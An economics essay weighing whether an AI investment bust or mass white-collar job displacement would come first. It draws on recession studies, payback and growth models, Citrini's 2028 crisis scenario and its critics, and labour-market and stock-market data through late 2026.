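Computers spread throughout the rich world, so if they caused jobless recoveries in the United States, they should have done so elsewhere. Graetz and Michaels (2016), in *Is Modern Technology Responsible for Jobless Recoveries?*, tested this with 71 recessions in 17 countries between 1970 and 2011. They counted a year as a recession if a country's GDP shrank for most of it, and the next two years as the recovery. They compared recoveries up to 1985 with later ones, using data on 28 industries.

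In the United States, employment grew by a little over 5% in the two years after recessions before 1990, but by just under 1% after recessions since 1990. Across the 17 countries, GDP recoveries were slower after 1985, but employment recoveries were not significantly slower. Industries with many routine tasks had deeper recessions than others, but this was already true before 1985 and did not get worse. The pattern, if anything, weakened slightly in industries whose work robots could take over.

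When Graetz and Michaels ran the same tests on American data alone, they found slower recoveries in routine-heavy industries, as Jaimovich and Siu had. So the American result is probably real, but technology cannot fully explain it. Graetz and Michaels point to conditions peculiar to the United States. For example, the decline of unions may have made it easier to replace workers in a slump, and extended unemployment benefits may have let people wait longer before taking a job. If weak unions are the reason, an AI bust would speed up displacement most in countries where firms can dismiss people easily.

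The study has two weaknesses as evidence against the recession effect. Its data stop in 2011, too early to show whether jobs lost in the Great Recession later came back. And industries that relied heavily on information technology show some sign of weaker employment growth in the first year of recoveries after 1985, though not in the second.

In *Labor-Market Polarization Over the Business Cycle*, Foote and Ryan raise a different doubt, using American data since the late 1970s. They find that recessions hit workers of all skill levels at about the same time, including the highly skilled workers whom technology had favoured. They also find no evidence that the loss of middle-skill jobs explained why unemployed people were finding work more slowly. In a later version, they add that middle-skill employment has long fluctuated more than other employment, partly because it is concentrated in volatile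 industries.

Some of the 88% would therefore have occurred in recessions even without new technology. This explains the timing of the losses better than their permanence. A carpenter whose trade is only volatile gets work again in the next boom, but many routine jobs did not return.

AI may also affect different jobs in the next recession. *This unprecedented shift in unemployment suggests AI could strand white-collar knowledge workers* (Ma, 2025) reports JPMorgan economist Murat Tasci's warning that firms might use a downturn to replace engineers, designers, lawyers and other professionals, who have usually come through recessions well. They hold nearly 45% of American jobs, up from 30% in the early 1980s. Tasci found it ominous that, for the first time, they made up a larger share of the unemployed than people from care and food-preparation jobs. But as professionals' share of jobs grew,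 their share of the unemployed would have risen even if each worker's risk had stayed the same. The group's size is a better reason for concern, because a jobless recovery among professionals would affect far more workers and wages than earlier jobless recoveries did.

### When automation pays for itself

A payback calculation shows how a bust can change one firm's decision in either direction. Suppose automating 10,000 hours of work a year would cost the firm $200,000 upfront. The work costs $30 an hour when people do it and $10 an hour when AI does it.

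payback in years = cost of switching ÷ (hours per year × saving per hour)

The firm saves $20 an hour on 10,000 hours of work, or $200,000 a year, and recovers its money in one year. After a bust it has fewer customers and only 9,000 hours of work to automate. How quickly it recovers its money then depends on the price of AI.

| Situation | Hours a year | AI price per hour | Saving a year | Payback |
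|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the bust | 10,000 | $10 | $200,000 | 1.0 years |
| After the bust, AI price unchanged | 9,000 | $10 | $180,000 | 1.1 years |
| After the bust, AI suppliers cut prices | 9,000 | $5 | $225,000 | 0.9 years |
| After the bust, AI suppliers fail | 9,000 | $20 | $90,000 | 2.2 years |

By itself, the drop in business makes automation slightly less attractive. The price of AI has to fall about 22%, to $7.78 an hour, to make up for a 10% fall in work. A price rise also matters more than a price cut of the same size. Starting from the second row, a cut of $10 an hour, which would make AI free, shortens the payback period by a third, while a rise of $10 doubles it.

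The mechanism that Kopytov and his co-authors describe would reduce the cost of switching. If $60,000 of the $200,000 is the time of staff who would otherwise be serving customers, and the slump has left those staff idle, the real cost is $140,000. The payback is about 0.8 years even if AI stays at $10, which is shorter than if the AI price halved but the staff were still busy.

Higher interest rates are a small obstacle to a project that pays back this quickly. If the rate on a $200,000 loan rose from 8% to 15%, the firm would pay an extra $14,000 over a year, which is less than a month's savings in the price-cut case. A bank's refusal to lend is a bigger obstacle, and so is a manager's fear that the firm will run out of cash before the savings arrive.

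A firm that has already automated cannot recover the $200,000, so it will keep using AI as long as the price stays below the $30 that a worker costs. If suppliers fail and the price rises from $10 to $20, firms that have not yet automated will postpone it, but this firm will not rehire anybody. A price rise after a bust would therefore slow further displacement without undoing what had already happened.

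### Caballero's model of a boom with a legacy

A bust also affects how much AI capacity remains in the long run. In *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (2026), the MIT economist Caballero argues that a boom based on overoptimistic share prices can still change the economy permanently if it lasts long enough.

Investment depends on valuation. Let *q* be the market value of installed capital, such as machines and data centres, divided by what it would cost to replace. When *q* is high, a firm that spends $1 on capital gets something that investors value at more than $1, so it builds. The model makes this exact:

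growth rate of capital = *ψ* × log *q* − *δ*

Here *δ* is the rate at which capital wears out and *ψ* measures how strongly investment responds to prices. With made-up values of 5% for *δ* and 0.5 for *ψ*, capital stays constant when *q* is about 1.11. If optimism raises *q* to 1.5, capital grows by about 15% a year.

AI then moves income to the owners of capital, because in the model AI systems perform workers' tasks and the systems' owners receive the earnings. If workers receive 65% of output at first and AI later does half as much work as people do, the workers' share drops to 65 ÷ 1.5, or about 43%. Their pay does not fall as long as output grows by at least half.

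Capital owners save more as they get richer, and their saving lowers interest rates. In a stable state, the interest rate is

*R* = *ρ* ÷ (1 + *θW*)

where *W* is the owners' wealth, *ρ* is the return they would require if they had no special wish to accumulate wealth, and *θ* is the strength of that wish. If *ρ* is 6%, the interest rate falls from 4% to 2% as *θW* rises from 0.5 to 2. Rich owners are willing to hold a large stock of capital at a return that poorer ones would refuse.

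This produces two stable states. The economy stays where it is only if the yearly income from a unit of capital covers its wear and the return that owners require. That income falls at first as capital becomes less scarce. It stays level while firms install AI, because AI systems and ordinary equipment then grow in step. It falls again once the economy runs out of data, electricity or firms able to absorb more AI. The required return falls steadily as owners get richer. Income therefore matches the required level when the economy has little capital and little AI, and again when it has a lot of both. Capital tends to shrink back to the low state if it is below a threshold between the two, and to grow towards the high state if it is above that threshold.

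Investors who judged returns correctly would never take the economy from the low state to the high one. High prices make sense once capital is plentiful, but not while it is still scarce. In Caballero's model, the economy needs a period in which investors expect too much. They believe that AI capital earns an extra return, which does not exist, and they give up the belief as results come in:

extra return expected after *t* years = initial belief ÷ (1 + *h* × *t*)

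The number *h* measures how fast investors learn. If they start by expecting 6 extra percentage points, that expectation falls to 3 points in four years when *h* is 0.25 and in one year when *h* is 1.

The outcome depends on whether capital crosses the threshold before the optimism runs out. The more capital is already in place, the less optimism the economy needs to reach the high state, and above the threshold it needs none. A correction after that point lowers share prices, but the economy continues to the high state and keeps its AI capital. If the correction comes earlier, prices crash and capital gradually shrinks to its original level as owners replace only some of the machines that wear out. Interest rates are high during the boom because building absorbs so much money, and they end up lower only if the boom succeeds.

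A correction can therefore either prevent AI from taking over much of the work or come too late to stop it. Caballero cites a study by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi in which long-term interest rates fell around major AI releases, as the model would predict if investors thought those releases brought the high state closer. This is weak support for the model, because long-term rates also fall when investors expect slower growth. The model's numbers are illustrative, and Caballero does not estimate where the threshold is or whether the American economy has crossed it.

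The model also leaves out unemployment, because wages adjust until everyone who supplies labour has a job. Caballero finds that wages never fall below their starting level, whether the boom succeeds or fails, but this result comes from an economy where nobody can become unemployed. A crash cannot cut off anyone's credit or reduce workers' pensions, because the model has no banks and its workers own no shares. The capitalists who financed the boom bear all the losses from overpriced shares.

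The short life of chips makes a lasting legacy less likely than the model might suggest. A high state can exist only if a unit of AI capital saves more in wages than its wear costs. If chips last five years, keeping capacity constant takes new spending of about 20% of their price each year.

### What would happen to the price of AI

AI would probably get cheaper in the first year or two after a bust. Suppose an hour of computing on a new chip has to cover $2 for the chip and $0.50 for electricity and staff. Nobody will buy the chip unless customers pay at least $2.50 an hour. Once someone owns it, though, they are better off selling the hour for anything above $0.50 than leaving the chip idle. Owners competing for too few customers could therefore cut the price by up to 80% before anyone switched off a machine. Something similar happened in telecom in 2001, when the price of long-distance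 capacity collapsed.

A bust would create spare computing capacity in several ways. AI start-ups, which buy a lot of computing, would close. Developers short of money would train fewer new models, which would free chips to run existing ones. Data centres already near completion would still open, because finishing them would cost little.

How long the spare capacity lasted would depend on the age of the chips. Suppose purchases had doubled every year before the bust, chips last five years, and nobody replaces them. Because most of the chips would be new, 97% of the capacity would still be running after one year, 77% after three, 52% after four and none after five. In practice, owners would start buying again as computing became scarce and its price recovered. A fast-growing boom would therefore leave a few years of cheap AI, followed by a shortage if investors were still unwilling to pay for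 chips.

Prices could also rise sooner. If investors have been covering part of the cost of the AI that firms buy, suppliers that lose this funding have to charge more or close. The survivors might face less competition and raise prices further, which would produce the $20 case in the payback example. But a bankrupt supplier's models and chips would still exist, and creditors would want to sell them to someone who could earn money from them. Customers can also switch to models that anyone can download and run. A lasting price rise is therefore less likely than a fall in the first years, although firms might have to rebuild some systems around a new supplier's model.

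The effect of tight credit on automation is harder to judge. The Great Recession was a severe credit crisis, yet Hershbein and Kahn found that hard-hit areas adopted more computers afterwards than other areas did. Tight credit evidently did not stop firms from automating where sales had fallen most. But banks tightened lending everywhere, so comparing areas cannot show how much more firms would have automated if loans had been easier to get. Computer makers also came through that recession largely intact, so firms had no reason to doubt that their suppliers would survive. After an AI investment bust, a cautious manager might hesitate to rebuild a department around a product whose maker could go out of business.

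The damage to research would take longest to appear. Cheap computing helps firms use existing models, but it does not help them automate work that those models cannot do. If developers cut research for two years, jobs that better models would have taken over might last about two years longer. Companies that pay for research out of profits could continue it, so the delay would be shorter if the bust mainly ruined start-ups and heavily indebted firms. Cancelled data centres would add to the delay, but only from the time they would have started supplying computing.

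A bust would therefore probably have opposite effects on different jobs. Where AI could already do the work, idle staff, cheap computing and pressure to cut costs would bring job losses forward, and the American evidence suggests that many would come within a year or so of the recession. Where the work needed better models, the bust would delay job losses. The overall effect depends on how capable AI is when investors lose confidence. If AI could do only a few whole jobs by then, the bust would mostly postpone mass displacement, perhaps beyond the period a forecast covers. If AI could do many office jobs but firms had not yet reorganised to use it, mass displacement could follow within a few years of the crash. A full financial crisis would slow automation more at small firms than at large ones, because small firms rely more on bank loans. Large companies with cash could automate during the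 slump and take customers from smaller rivals.

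## Could AI job losses come first and cause the crash?

No technology has yet caused a crash by displacing large numbers of well-paid workers. In February 2026, Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, described how AI might do so in *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence*, better known as "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis". The paper is written as a memo from June 2028, when American unemployment has reached 10.2% and the S&P 500 is 38% below its October 2026 peak. Citrini presents this as a scenario, not a prediction.

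### From layoffs to mortgages

Job losses could come before a crash, even though share prices react within minutes, because the first layoffs would be good news for shareholders. In this scenario, AI succeeds at first, so firms lay off office staff, profit margins widen and shares rise. Firms spend part of the savings on more AI, which lets them lay off more people.

In the memo, laid-off workers take worse jobs. One product manager goes from earning $180,000 a year to $45,000 as an Uber driver, and many like her push down pay in the jobs they move into. High earners can live on savings for two or three quarters, so the fall in spending is delayed. By the second quarter of 2027, the United States is in recession.

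Lenders then start to lose money. Private credit funds have financed the purchase of many software firms, assuming that customers would keep renewing their subscriptions. But a customer that cuts 15% of its staff also cancels 15% of its software licences, and other customers use AI to write their own software instead. Software loans begin to default in the third quarter of 2027. Life insurers supplied much of the money for these loans from households' savings, and regulators tell them to hold more capital. Markets crash in November. By mid-2028 house prices are falling in San Francisco, Seattle and Austin, and investors have begun to doubt the mortgages of borrowers with excellent credit.

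In Citrini's scenario, mass job displacement is followed by a general crash, but AI investment does not collapse, and the companies building AI are among the last to suffer. Nvidia's revenue keeps setting records as the economy weakens, and the big cloud companies still spend $150 billion to $200 billion a quarter on data centres.

Each link depends on a further condition:

| Link | What it needs |
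|---|---|
| Firms replace office staff | AI does whole jobs for less than a salary, and firms adopt it within a few years |
| Spending falls | Displaced workers find no comparable pay, and profits, lower prices and public support do not fill the gap |
| Software loans default | Lenders have relied on subscription income that disappears |
| Prime mortgages weaken | Pay falls a long way and for good, for many borrowers in the same places |
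| Shares crash | Investors have not already allowed for all this in prices |

### How markets reacted

Citrini published the memo on a Sunday. The next day the S&P 500 fell 1.0%, the Dow 1.7% and the Nasdaq Composite 1.1%, according to CBA's *US stocks drop as investors weigh AI, tariff impact* (2026). But President Trump had also announced over the weekend that temporary tariffs would rise from 10% to 15%.

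Individual shares are more informative. American Express fell 7.2% and Capital One fell 8.8%, which *Stock Market Update*, a market summary from Briefing.com, links to fears that AI would reduce spending by high earners. Tariffs do not obviously explain why card companies fell at least seven times as far as the S&P 500. Other losses had competing explanations. The private equity firm KKR fell 8.9%, days after news that another lender, Blue Owl, was restricting withdrawals. IBM fell 13.1% on news that Anthropic's Claude could modernise programs written in COBOL, an old programming language. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that a self-published work of fiction had helped cause a market dip, perhaps for the first time.

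This reaction is evidence of what investors feared, but hardly any evidence that they were right. It also points to a problem with the idea that job losses would come first. The more plausible the chain from job losses to a crash looks, the earlier investors will sell, perhaps years before the employment rate has fallen by 2 points. Job losses can come first only if investors misjudge them, or if the profits from layoffs outweigh the expected damage for long enough.

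### How much spending would disappear

Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, turns much the same story into a model, as a stress test of the economy. Its simplest result is one multiplication:

fall in consumer spending = the affected group's share of spending × the share of income it loses

The top fifth of American earners, who include many of the office workers most exposed to AI, account for between 47% and 65% of consumer spending. Chen's central estimate is 59%. If this group lost 10% of its income and cut spending in proportion, total consumer spending would fall by 5.9%, or about 4% of GDP. Consumer spending fell by 5.0% in the 2007–09 recession.

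The group would lose 10% of its income if one in five of its members lost half their pay. That is close to the most severe of the three levels of disruption Anthropic has outlined. Jassem (2026) reports in *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* that it would take four years.

The multiplication probably overstates the fall in spending. Well-off people can draw on savings, many do work that AI cannot take over soon, and some own shares that would gain from automation. When Chen weights each income group by its exposure to AI, the same 10% shock reduces spending by 3.9%.

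Fear of layoffs works in the other direction, by making people who still have jobs spend less. Citrini's rule of thumb is that a 2% fall in white-collar employment would cut discretionary spending by 3% to 4%. Citrini also puts white-collar workers' share of that spending at about 75%, so even if everyone laid off stopped discretionary spending altogether, the total would drop by only about 1.5%. The rest would have to come from people who keep their jobs but take pay cuts or save more in case they are next.

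*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) suggests that AI may be slowing hiring without raising unemployment. Slower hiring would be a weak trigger for a crash, because a 23-year-old who cannot find a first job has little spending to cut and no mortgage to default on.

### Would firms stop in time?

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) shows why competition could keep firms automating even when they can see their customers running out of money. Each firm keeps all the savings from its layoffs but bears only a small part of the lost spending.

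Suppose a firm replaces a worker paid $100,000 a year with an AI system that costs $30,000, saving $70,000. New work or benefits replace 30% of the worker's lost pay. The worker would have spent half of the other $70,000 on the products of firms in the same market, so those firms together lose $35,000 in sales. If there are ten equal firms, the one that made the layoff loses only $3,500 of that and comes out $66,500 ahead, while the ten together gain $35,000. With these numbers, firms in the model automate almost twice as much as they would if they could agree on a common rate. Automating is each firm's best choice no matter what its rivals do, so firms automate this much even if they foresee the result.

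The assumption about spending fits a whole economy better than a single industry. Accountants spend very little on accountancy, for example, so laying them off barely reduces demand for it. The model also covers only one decision and includes no lenders or share prices. It explains why firms might not hold back from cutting jobs, but does not show that a crash would follow.

Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, answered Citrini within days with *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), which points out that technologies usually spread slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. Daily use of generative AI at work had been stable, and job adverts for software engineers were up 11% on the year. This evidence from early 2026 cannot rule out a change in 2027. But slow adoption would break the first link, since it nearly eliminated the fall in paid hours in Esposito and Zhang's model.

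Citadel also argues that computing costs would limit automation. If firms tried to replace office workers quickly, demand for computing would raise its price until some people were cheaper than AI. In Citrini's memo, an AI agent costing $200 a month does the work of the $180,000-a-year product manager. Computing would have to become 75 times as expensive before the agent cost as much as she did.

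Whether $200 a month is realistic depends on how difficult the work is. In *The Economics of Intelligence*, a later Citadel paper, Flight (2026) argues that computing needs grow with the square of a task's complexity. If so, a job nine times as complex as the one that $200 buys would need 81 times the computing, or about $194,000 a year, and the product manager would be cheaper. But Chen assumes that the cost of using AI falls 30% a year. After one year, the bill would be about $136,000, and the product manager would no longer be cheaper. Scarce computing could therefore delay displacement by years only if its price stopped falling.

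### Do profits and lower prices fill the gap?

Citadel's broader objection is that somebody has to buy what AI produces. Citrini writes of "ghost GDP", output that appears in the national accounts without reaching households. Citadel replies that output cannot rise while total demand collapses, because the accounts define output as the sum of consumption, investment, government spending and net exports. This is correct, but it does not rule out a recession, in which firms produce less because they sell less. Output does eventually shrink in Citrini's scenario.

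How much consumption falls depends on what the owners of AI do with their profits. In Chen's model, people spend 85 cents of every dollar of wages and 15 cents of every dollar of profit. Citrini imagines labour's share of output dropping from 56% to 46% in four years. At Chen's spending rates, consumption would fall from 54% of output to 47%, and output would have to grow by 15% to keep consumption from falling.

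Chen acknowledges that studies put spending out of capital income at 30 to 40 cents of each dollar. At 35 cents, consumption falls from 63% of output to 58%, and 9% growth in output would make up for it. Over four years that is about 2% a year, which is ordinary growth for the United States. The same shift within 18 months would probably cause a recession.

Owners can also invest their profits, and governments can tax them and support people who lose their jobs. Citadel therefore thinks a lasting fall in demand would require much faster adoption, almost total replacement of workers, no government response, hardly any new investment and unlimited computing, all at once. A crash would not require all five, only a year or two in which pay disappears faster than other spending replaces it. Some of the investment would not help American workers either, because money spent on imported chips supports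 demand abroad. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports another counter-argument, that wages can lag behind output for decades, as in Engels' pause.

Falling prices do more to protect jobs. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) models a labour market in which AI systems apply for vacancies alongside people. Cheap AI lets firms cut prices and expand, which keeps people employed. If customers hardly respond to lower prices, AI adds 7.2 percentage points to unemployment, which would raise it from today's 4.0% to 11.2%, above Citrini's 10.2%. If customers respond strongly, AI adds almost nothing. Bloch (2026) makes a similar argument in *The 2028 Global Intelligence Boom*, a memo that reverses Citrini's scenario and puts unemployment at 3.1% in June 2028.

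Chen lists three reasons why lower prices might not rescue demand. Firms with little competition may keep the savings as profit. Households spend much of their money on housing, health care and education, where AI may not cut costs much. Debts are also fixed in dollars, so cheaper software and legal advice do not reduce a mortgage payment. A family's wages could buy more and the family could still be closer to default.

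### From lost pay to bad loans

Chen calculates the chance that a borrower defaults from two numbers, the ratio of income to debt payments (*r*) and how much income varies (*σ*):

chance of default in a year = Φ(−ln *r* ÷ *σ*)

Φ converts the result into a probability using the bell curve. Chen sets *σ* at 0.2 and assumes a prime borrower earns 1.5 times their debt payments. Taken literally, this means the borrower spends two-thirds of their income on debt, far more than lenders normally allow. The last column applies the same formula to a borrower who spends 40% of their income on debt.

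| Permanent loss of income | Chance of default, income 1.5 times payments | Chance of default, income 2.5 times payments |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | Under 0.01% |
| 20% | 18% | 0.03% |
| 30% | 40% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 92% | 13% |

The first borrower is in trouble after a modest pay cut, while the second is fairly safe until pay halves. Real borrowers also have living expenses, so the true figure is somewhere between the two columns. Prime mortgages would probably hold up under a general squeeze on professional pay, but not if many people's pay fell from $180,000 to $45,000.

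Defaults would also need to spread. Chen says a national mortgage crisis requires permanent income losses that hit many similar borrowers at once and that the borrowers cannot escape by refinancing. House prices fell 40% in Detroit when its car industry declined and 30% in Houston after the oil bust of the 1980s, but neither caused a national crisis by itself. Defaults confined to a few technology cities might not cause one either.

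Software loans could fail sooner, for reasons that have little to do with jobs. If customers cancel subscriptions because they have fewer staff, displacement has caused the defaults. But customers might also cancel because AI can write the software, and then the lender loses money even if nobody has been laid off. Citrini's chain includes both causes, but only the first supports the claim that job losses come before the crash.

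Investors disagree about how dangerous these loans are. In an April 2026 podcast, Citi (2026) expected problems in software and other sectors exposed to AI to take quarters or years to play out. At a Milken Institute (2026) panel, one speaker thought private credit posed no systemic risk because many more lenders share the losses than in 2008, while the bond investor Jeffrey Gundlach compared its growth to the dot-com and mortgage booms. LSEG's *Would you credit it* puts bank loans to private credit funds at $56 billion at the end of 2024, equal to about 5% of the size of the American private credit industry. A loss on that scale would hurt some banks without endangering the system. Citrini's route through life insurers is harder to dismiss because it does not depend on banks.

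### When the feedback runs away

Chen's full model describes how labour's share of income changes over time:

change in labour's share = − direct replacement by AI − feedback from weak sales + new tasks for people

Weak sales reduce profits, and firms respond by automating more. Labour's share of income holds up if new tasks appear quickly enough. Otherwise, it may settle at a lower level or collapse, depending on how fast AI improves. Chen finds that a crisis needs strong feedback, fast AI adoption and spending concentrated among high earners all at once. If any one of these is missing, the effects are much milder.

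Chen ran the model 2,000 times with different assumptions. In the middle case, new tasks absorbed the displaced workers. In about 14% of runs, demand fell short by more than 30%. The 14% is the share of Chen's chosen assumptions that lead to a crisis, so it is weak evidence of how likely a crisis is.

Chen's model is also internally inconsistent. It includes a formula for the speed of AI improvement above which labour's share collapses. With the paper's own values and no new tasks, this threshold is about 44% a year, and new tasks would raise it. Yet labour's share collapses in the simulation of Chen's most extreme scenario, which assumes only 40%. So neither the formula nor the simulation is a reliable guide to the speed at which the collapse begins.

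Evidence for the first step is thin as well. Chen compares 22 broad groups of occupations and finds that wages grew more slowly from 2019 to 2023 in the groups more exposed to AI. But wages in those groups had also grown more slowly before 2019, and the extra slowdown afterwards is too small to distinguish from chance. Employment growth was not significantly related to exposure. In July 2026, Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, also saw no significant effect of AI on the American labour market, according to *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

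### Could automation run out of money?

Job losses might also bring down AI investment directly, which does not happen in Citrini's scenario. Workers' savings help to pay for data centres, partly through pension funds and insurers. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, ask when automation can do without that money. They call this point breakaway, and it arrives when the following surplus is no longer negative:

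breakaway surplus = saving by the owners of capital and AI − investment needed to continue automating

Suppose an economy produces 100 a year. Owners of ordinary capital receive 35, owners of AI receive 5 and workers receive 60. Owners save 30% of their income and workers save 5%, so owners save 12 and workers save 3. If continued automation costs 14 a year, 2 of that must come from workers' savings. Once AI takes over more work, its owners receive 20 and workers receive 45. Owners now save 16.5, which covers the 14 without workers' savings. But if automating this fast costs 20 a year, total saving of 18.75 is too little, and the build-out has to slow down.

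In one version of Edhan and Hellman's model, the same advance costs five times as much when AI does 90% of tasks as when it does 50%, unless the target pace falls. An economy can reach breakaway while people still do much of the work. Automation can keep paying for itself even when a further step reduces output, because it moves income to the owners who fund it.

The loss of workers' savings is unlikely to stop the build-out. If owners save a larger share of their income than workers do, moving income to them raises total saving. In the example, the money runs out only because the cost of automation rises faster than saving. Edhan and Hellman also leave out share prices and foreign lenders, who could cover a shortage.

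In Chen's model, the economy fails because owners save too much and buy too little, while in Edhan and Hellman's it runs short of savings. The two problems are unlikely to occur together, so neither paper strengthens the other's case for a crash.

### Signs that the chain has started

Citrini and Chen name several early signs. In the memo, professionals who lose income first borrow against their homes, withdraw retirement savings and run up credit card debt, and only later fall behind on their mortgages. Chen would look for payments more than 90 days late among borrowers with credit scores above 780 in technology cities. But a crash in AI shares could produce the same distress, because many technology workers receive part of their pay in shares. Timing and company profits help distinguish the two causes.

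| Observation | If job losses come first | If falling shares come first |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments by borrowers with high credit scores | Rise while shares are still near their peak | Rise after shares and bonuses fall |
| Profits at firms that lay off office staff | Rise | Fall, or were already falling |
| Spending by the top fifth of earners | Falls while output per hour grows quickly | Falls along with share prices |
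| Software companies' income from existing customers | Shrinks as customers cut staff | Shrinks as start-up customers close |

Losses on private loans are a poor guide to timing. Chen notes that private credit funds usually report values 60 to 90 days late and base them on models instead of market prices. A loan could go bad before shares fell, with the loss appearing in the accounts only afterwards.

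AI shares had already fallen steeply by late 2026, so a rise in late payments during 2027 would be consistent with either job losses or the financial correction coming first. Job losses would be the more convincing cause if the borrowers who fell behind had been laid off by profitable firms and had owned few shares. Chen's test for rejecting the mortgage link is simpler. If borrowers with high credit scores in technology cities still pay at least as reliably as those elsewhere, that part of the chain has not begun.

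## Which has come first so far?

By 5 December 2026, the United States had experienced milder versions of mass displacement and an AI investment bust, but neither in full. The effect on jobs came first. Firms were hiring fewer young people for AI-exposed work by 2025 at the latest, whereas AI shares peaked in October 2026. Few workers had lost their jobs when the shares fell.

### The record on jobs

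The main evidence of early displacement comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), the August 2026 update of the Stanford preprint that had put young workers' shortfall at 16%. It uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. The main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. Occupations are sorted into five groups by exposure to AI.

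Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. If both sets had started with 100 jobs, the more exposed set would have ended with 89, which is 19% fewer than the 110 in the other. Almost half of that gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs, so it does not mean that 19% of young people in exposed jobs lost them. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%.

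By the simpler measure, the gap widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. The old figure of 16% is not comparable with the 19% because it came from a more complicated estimate that adjusted for changes at each firm.

Two findings suggest that AI is at least partly responsible. Young workers lost ground mainly because firms hired fewer of them, and the declines were concentrated in occupations where people tend to hand whole tasks to AI. Employment was flat or rose where AI mostly assists people, a difference that a general slump in hiring would not obviously produce. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their results as descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the decline. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap than ADP's data.

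The starting date is also uncertain. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) brief covering studies up to July 2026, cites two papers that found hiring in exposed occupations began to fall after the Federal Reserve started raising interest rates in March 2022, but before ChatGPT came out. Once Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for other explanations, the decline among entry-level workers was not notable until 2024. That date fits an AI explanation better, because by then models had improved and more firms were using them.

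SIEPR finds little sign of harm beyond young workers. Since 2022, unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. In Census Bureau data, only 5% of firms report that AI has affected their employment, and as many report gains as losses.

Studies from other countries disagree about young workers. The Banque de France reported in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in AI-exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. That resembles the American pattern. The news site Head Topics reported in November 2026 that Statistics Canada had found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Canadian employers also hired fewer young people for jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that something else was holding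 hiring back.

The official US jobs figures for November, published on 4 December, were weak, but the weakness was mostly in work that language models do not do. Rainey reports that payrolls fell by 6,000, when analysts had expected growth of about 90,000. Leisure and hospitality lost 31,000 jobs, and transport and warehousing lost 13,000. Unemployment still fell from 4.1% to 4.0% because the labour force shrank by about 178,000.

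Economists interpreted this in opposite ways. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics argued that employers could add few jobs because hardly anyone was left to hire. Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union described a country stuck with little hiring and little firing. Long's description fits the experience of young workers, who suffer most when firms stop recruiting. But it applies to the whole economy, so AI need not be the cause.

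| Date of the figure | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2022, after March | Hiring in AI-exposed occupations starts to fall, before ChatGPT's release in November |
| 2024 | The decline among entry-level workers becomes notable after controls |
| July 2025 | Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed jobs is 15% below the level it would have reached at their peers' pace |
| Early 2026 | Unemployment among recent graduates is 5.6%, up 1.6 points in three years |
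| June 2026 | The gap for 22- to 25-year-olds reaches 19% |
| November 2026 | Payrolls fall by 6,000 and unemployment is 4.0%; 80.7% of people aged 25 to 54 have jobs |

The last figure is only a tenth of the way from its recent high to the threshold for mass displacement, and ordinary fluctuations could explain a drop that size.

### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

Headlines about AI and jobs often rely on a monthly count of announced job cuts published by Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs. Employers announced 75,321 cuts in November, 71% more than in October, but the total for the first eleven months of the year was 692,510, 41% lower than a year earlier (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). Employers attributed 20,992 of the November cuts to AI, more than 16 times October's figure, and 142,393 of the cuts for the year so far, up 160%,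 according to 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese summary of the same report.

A number that grows 16-fold in a month cannot be a good measure of AI's abilities, because they change more gradually. The number depends on when a few large employers publish their plans, which may take years to carry out. In November, for example, Procter & Gamble said it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030.

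Employers also choose which reason to give for layoffs. SIEPR suggests that some of these cuts free up cash for AI investment or undo over-hiring during the pandemic. A company that dismisses people to pay for data centres can truthfully name AI as the reason, even though AI has not taken over their work. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, thinks tech companies are "AI-washing" their layoffs, although he has a motive to play down AI's effect on jobs because his company sells it.

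The count can also be too low, because a firm that does not replace someone who leaves has no layoff to announce. Human resources executives say AI's effects are easier to see in merged roles and in posts that firms decide not to fill. Lower hiring is the main way young workers lost ground in the ADP data.

According to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), the firms citing AI for job cuts now include makers of consumer goods and insurers as well as technology companies. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts in November, their highest monthly total on record. They are not building data centres on the scale of the cloud companies, so the need to pay for chips is a less likely explanation for their cuts.

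Even at face value, the numbers are small. If all 142,393 cuts had fallen on people aged 25 to 54, and none of them had found other work, their employment rate would have dropped by about 0.1 percentage points.

### The record on markets

The S&P 500 reached its record close on 6 October, according to Lichtenberg's *BNP Paribas sees 'panic selling'* (2026). The Nasdaq 100 peaked at about the same time.

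| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 October | S&P 500 closes at a record |
| 2 November | Nasdaq 100 closes in a correction, its third of the year |
| 12 November | Jensen Huang resigns as chief executive of Nvidia |
| 19 November | Anthropic's shares start trading and rise 17% |
| 20 November | S&P 500 and Dow close more than 10% below their records |
| 23 November | Nvidia reinstates Huang and its shares rise 31% |
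| 25 November | Nasdaq 100 falls to 20% below its record during the day, then recovers |
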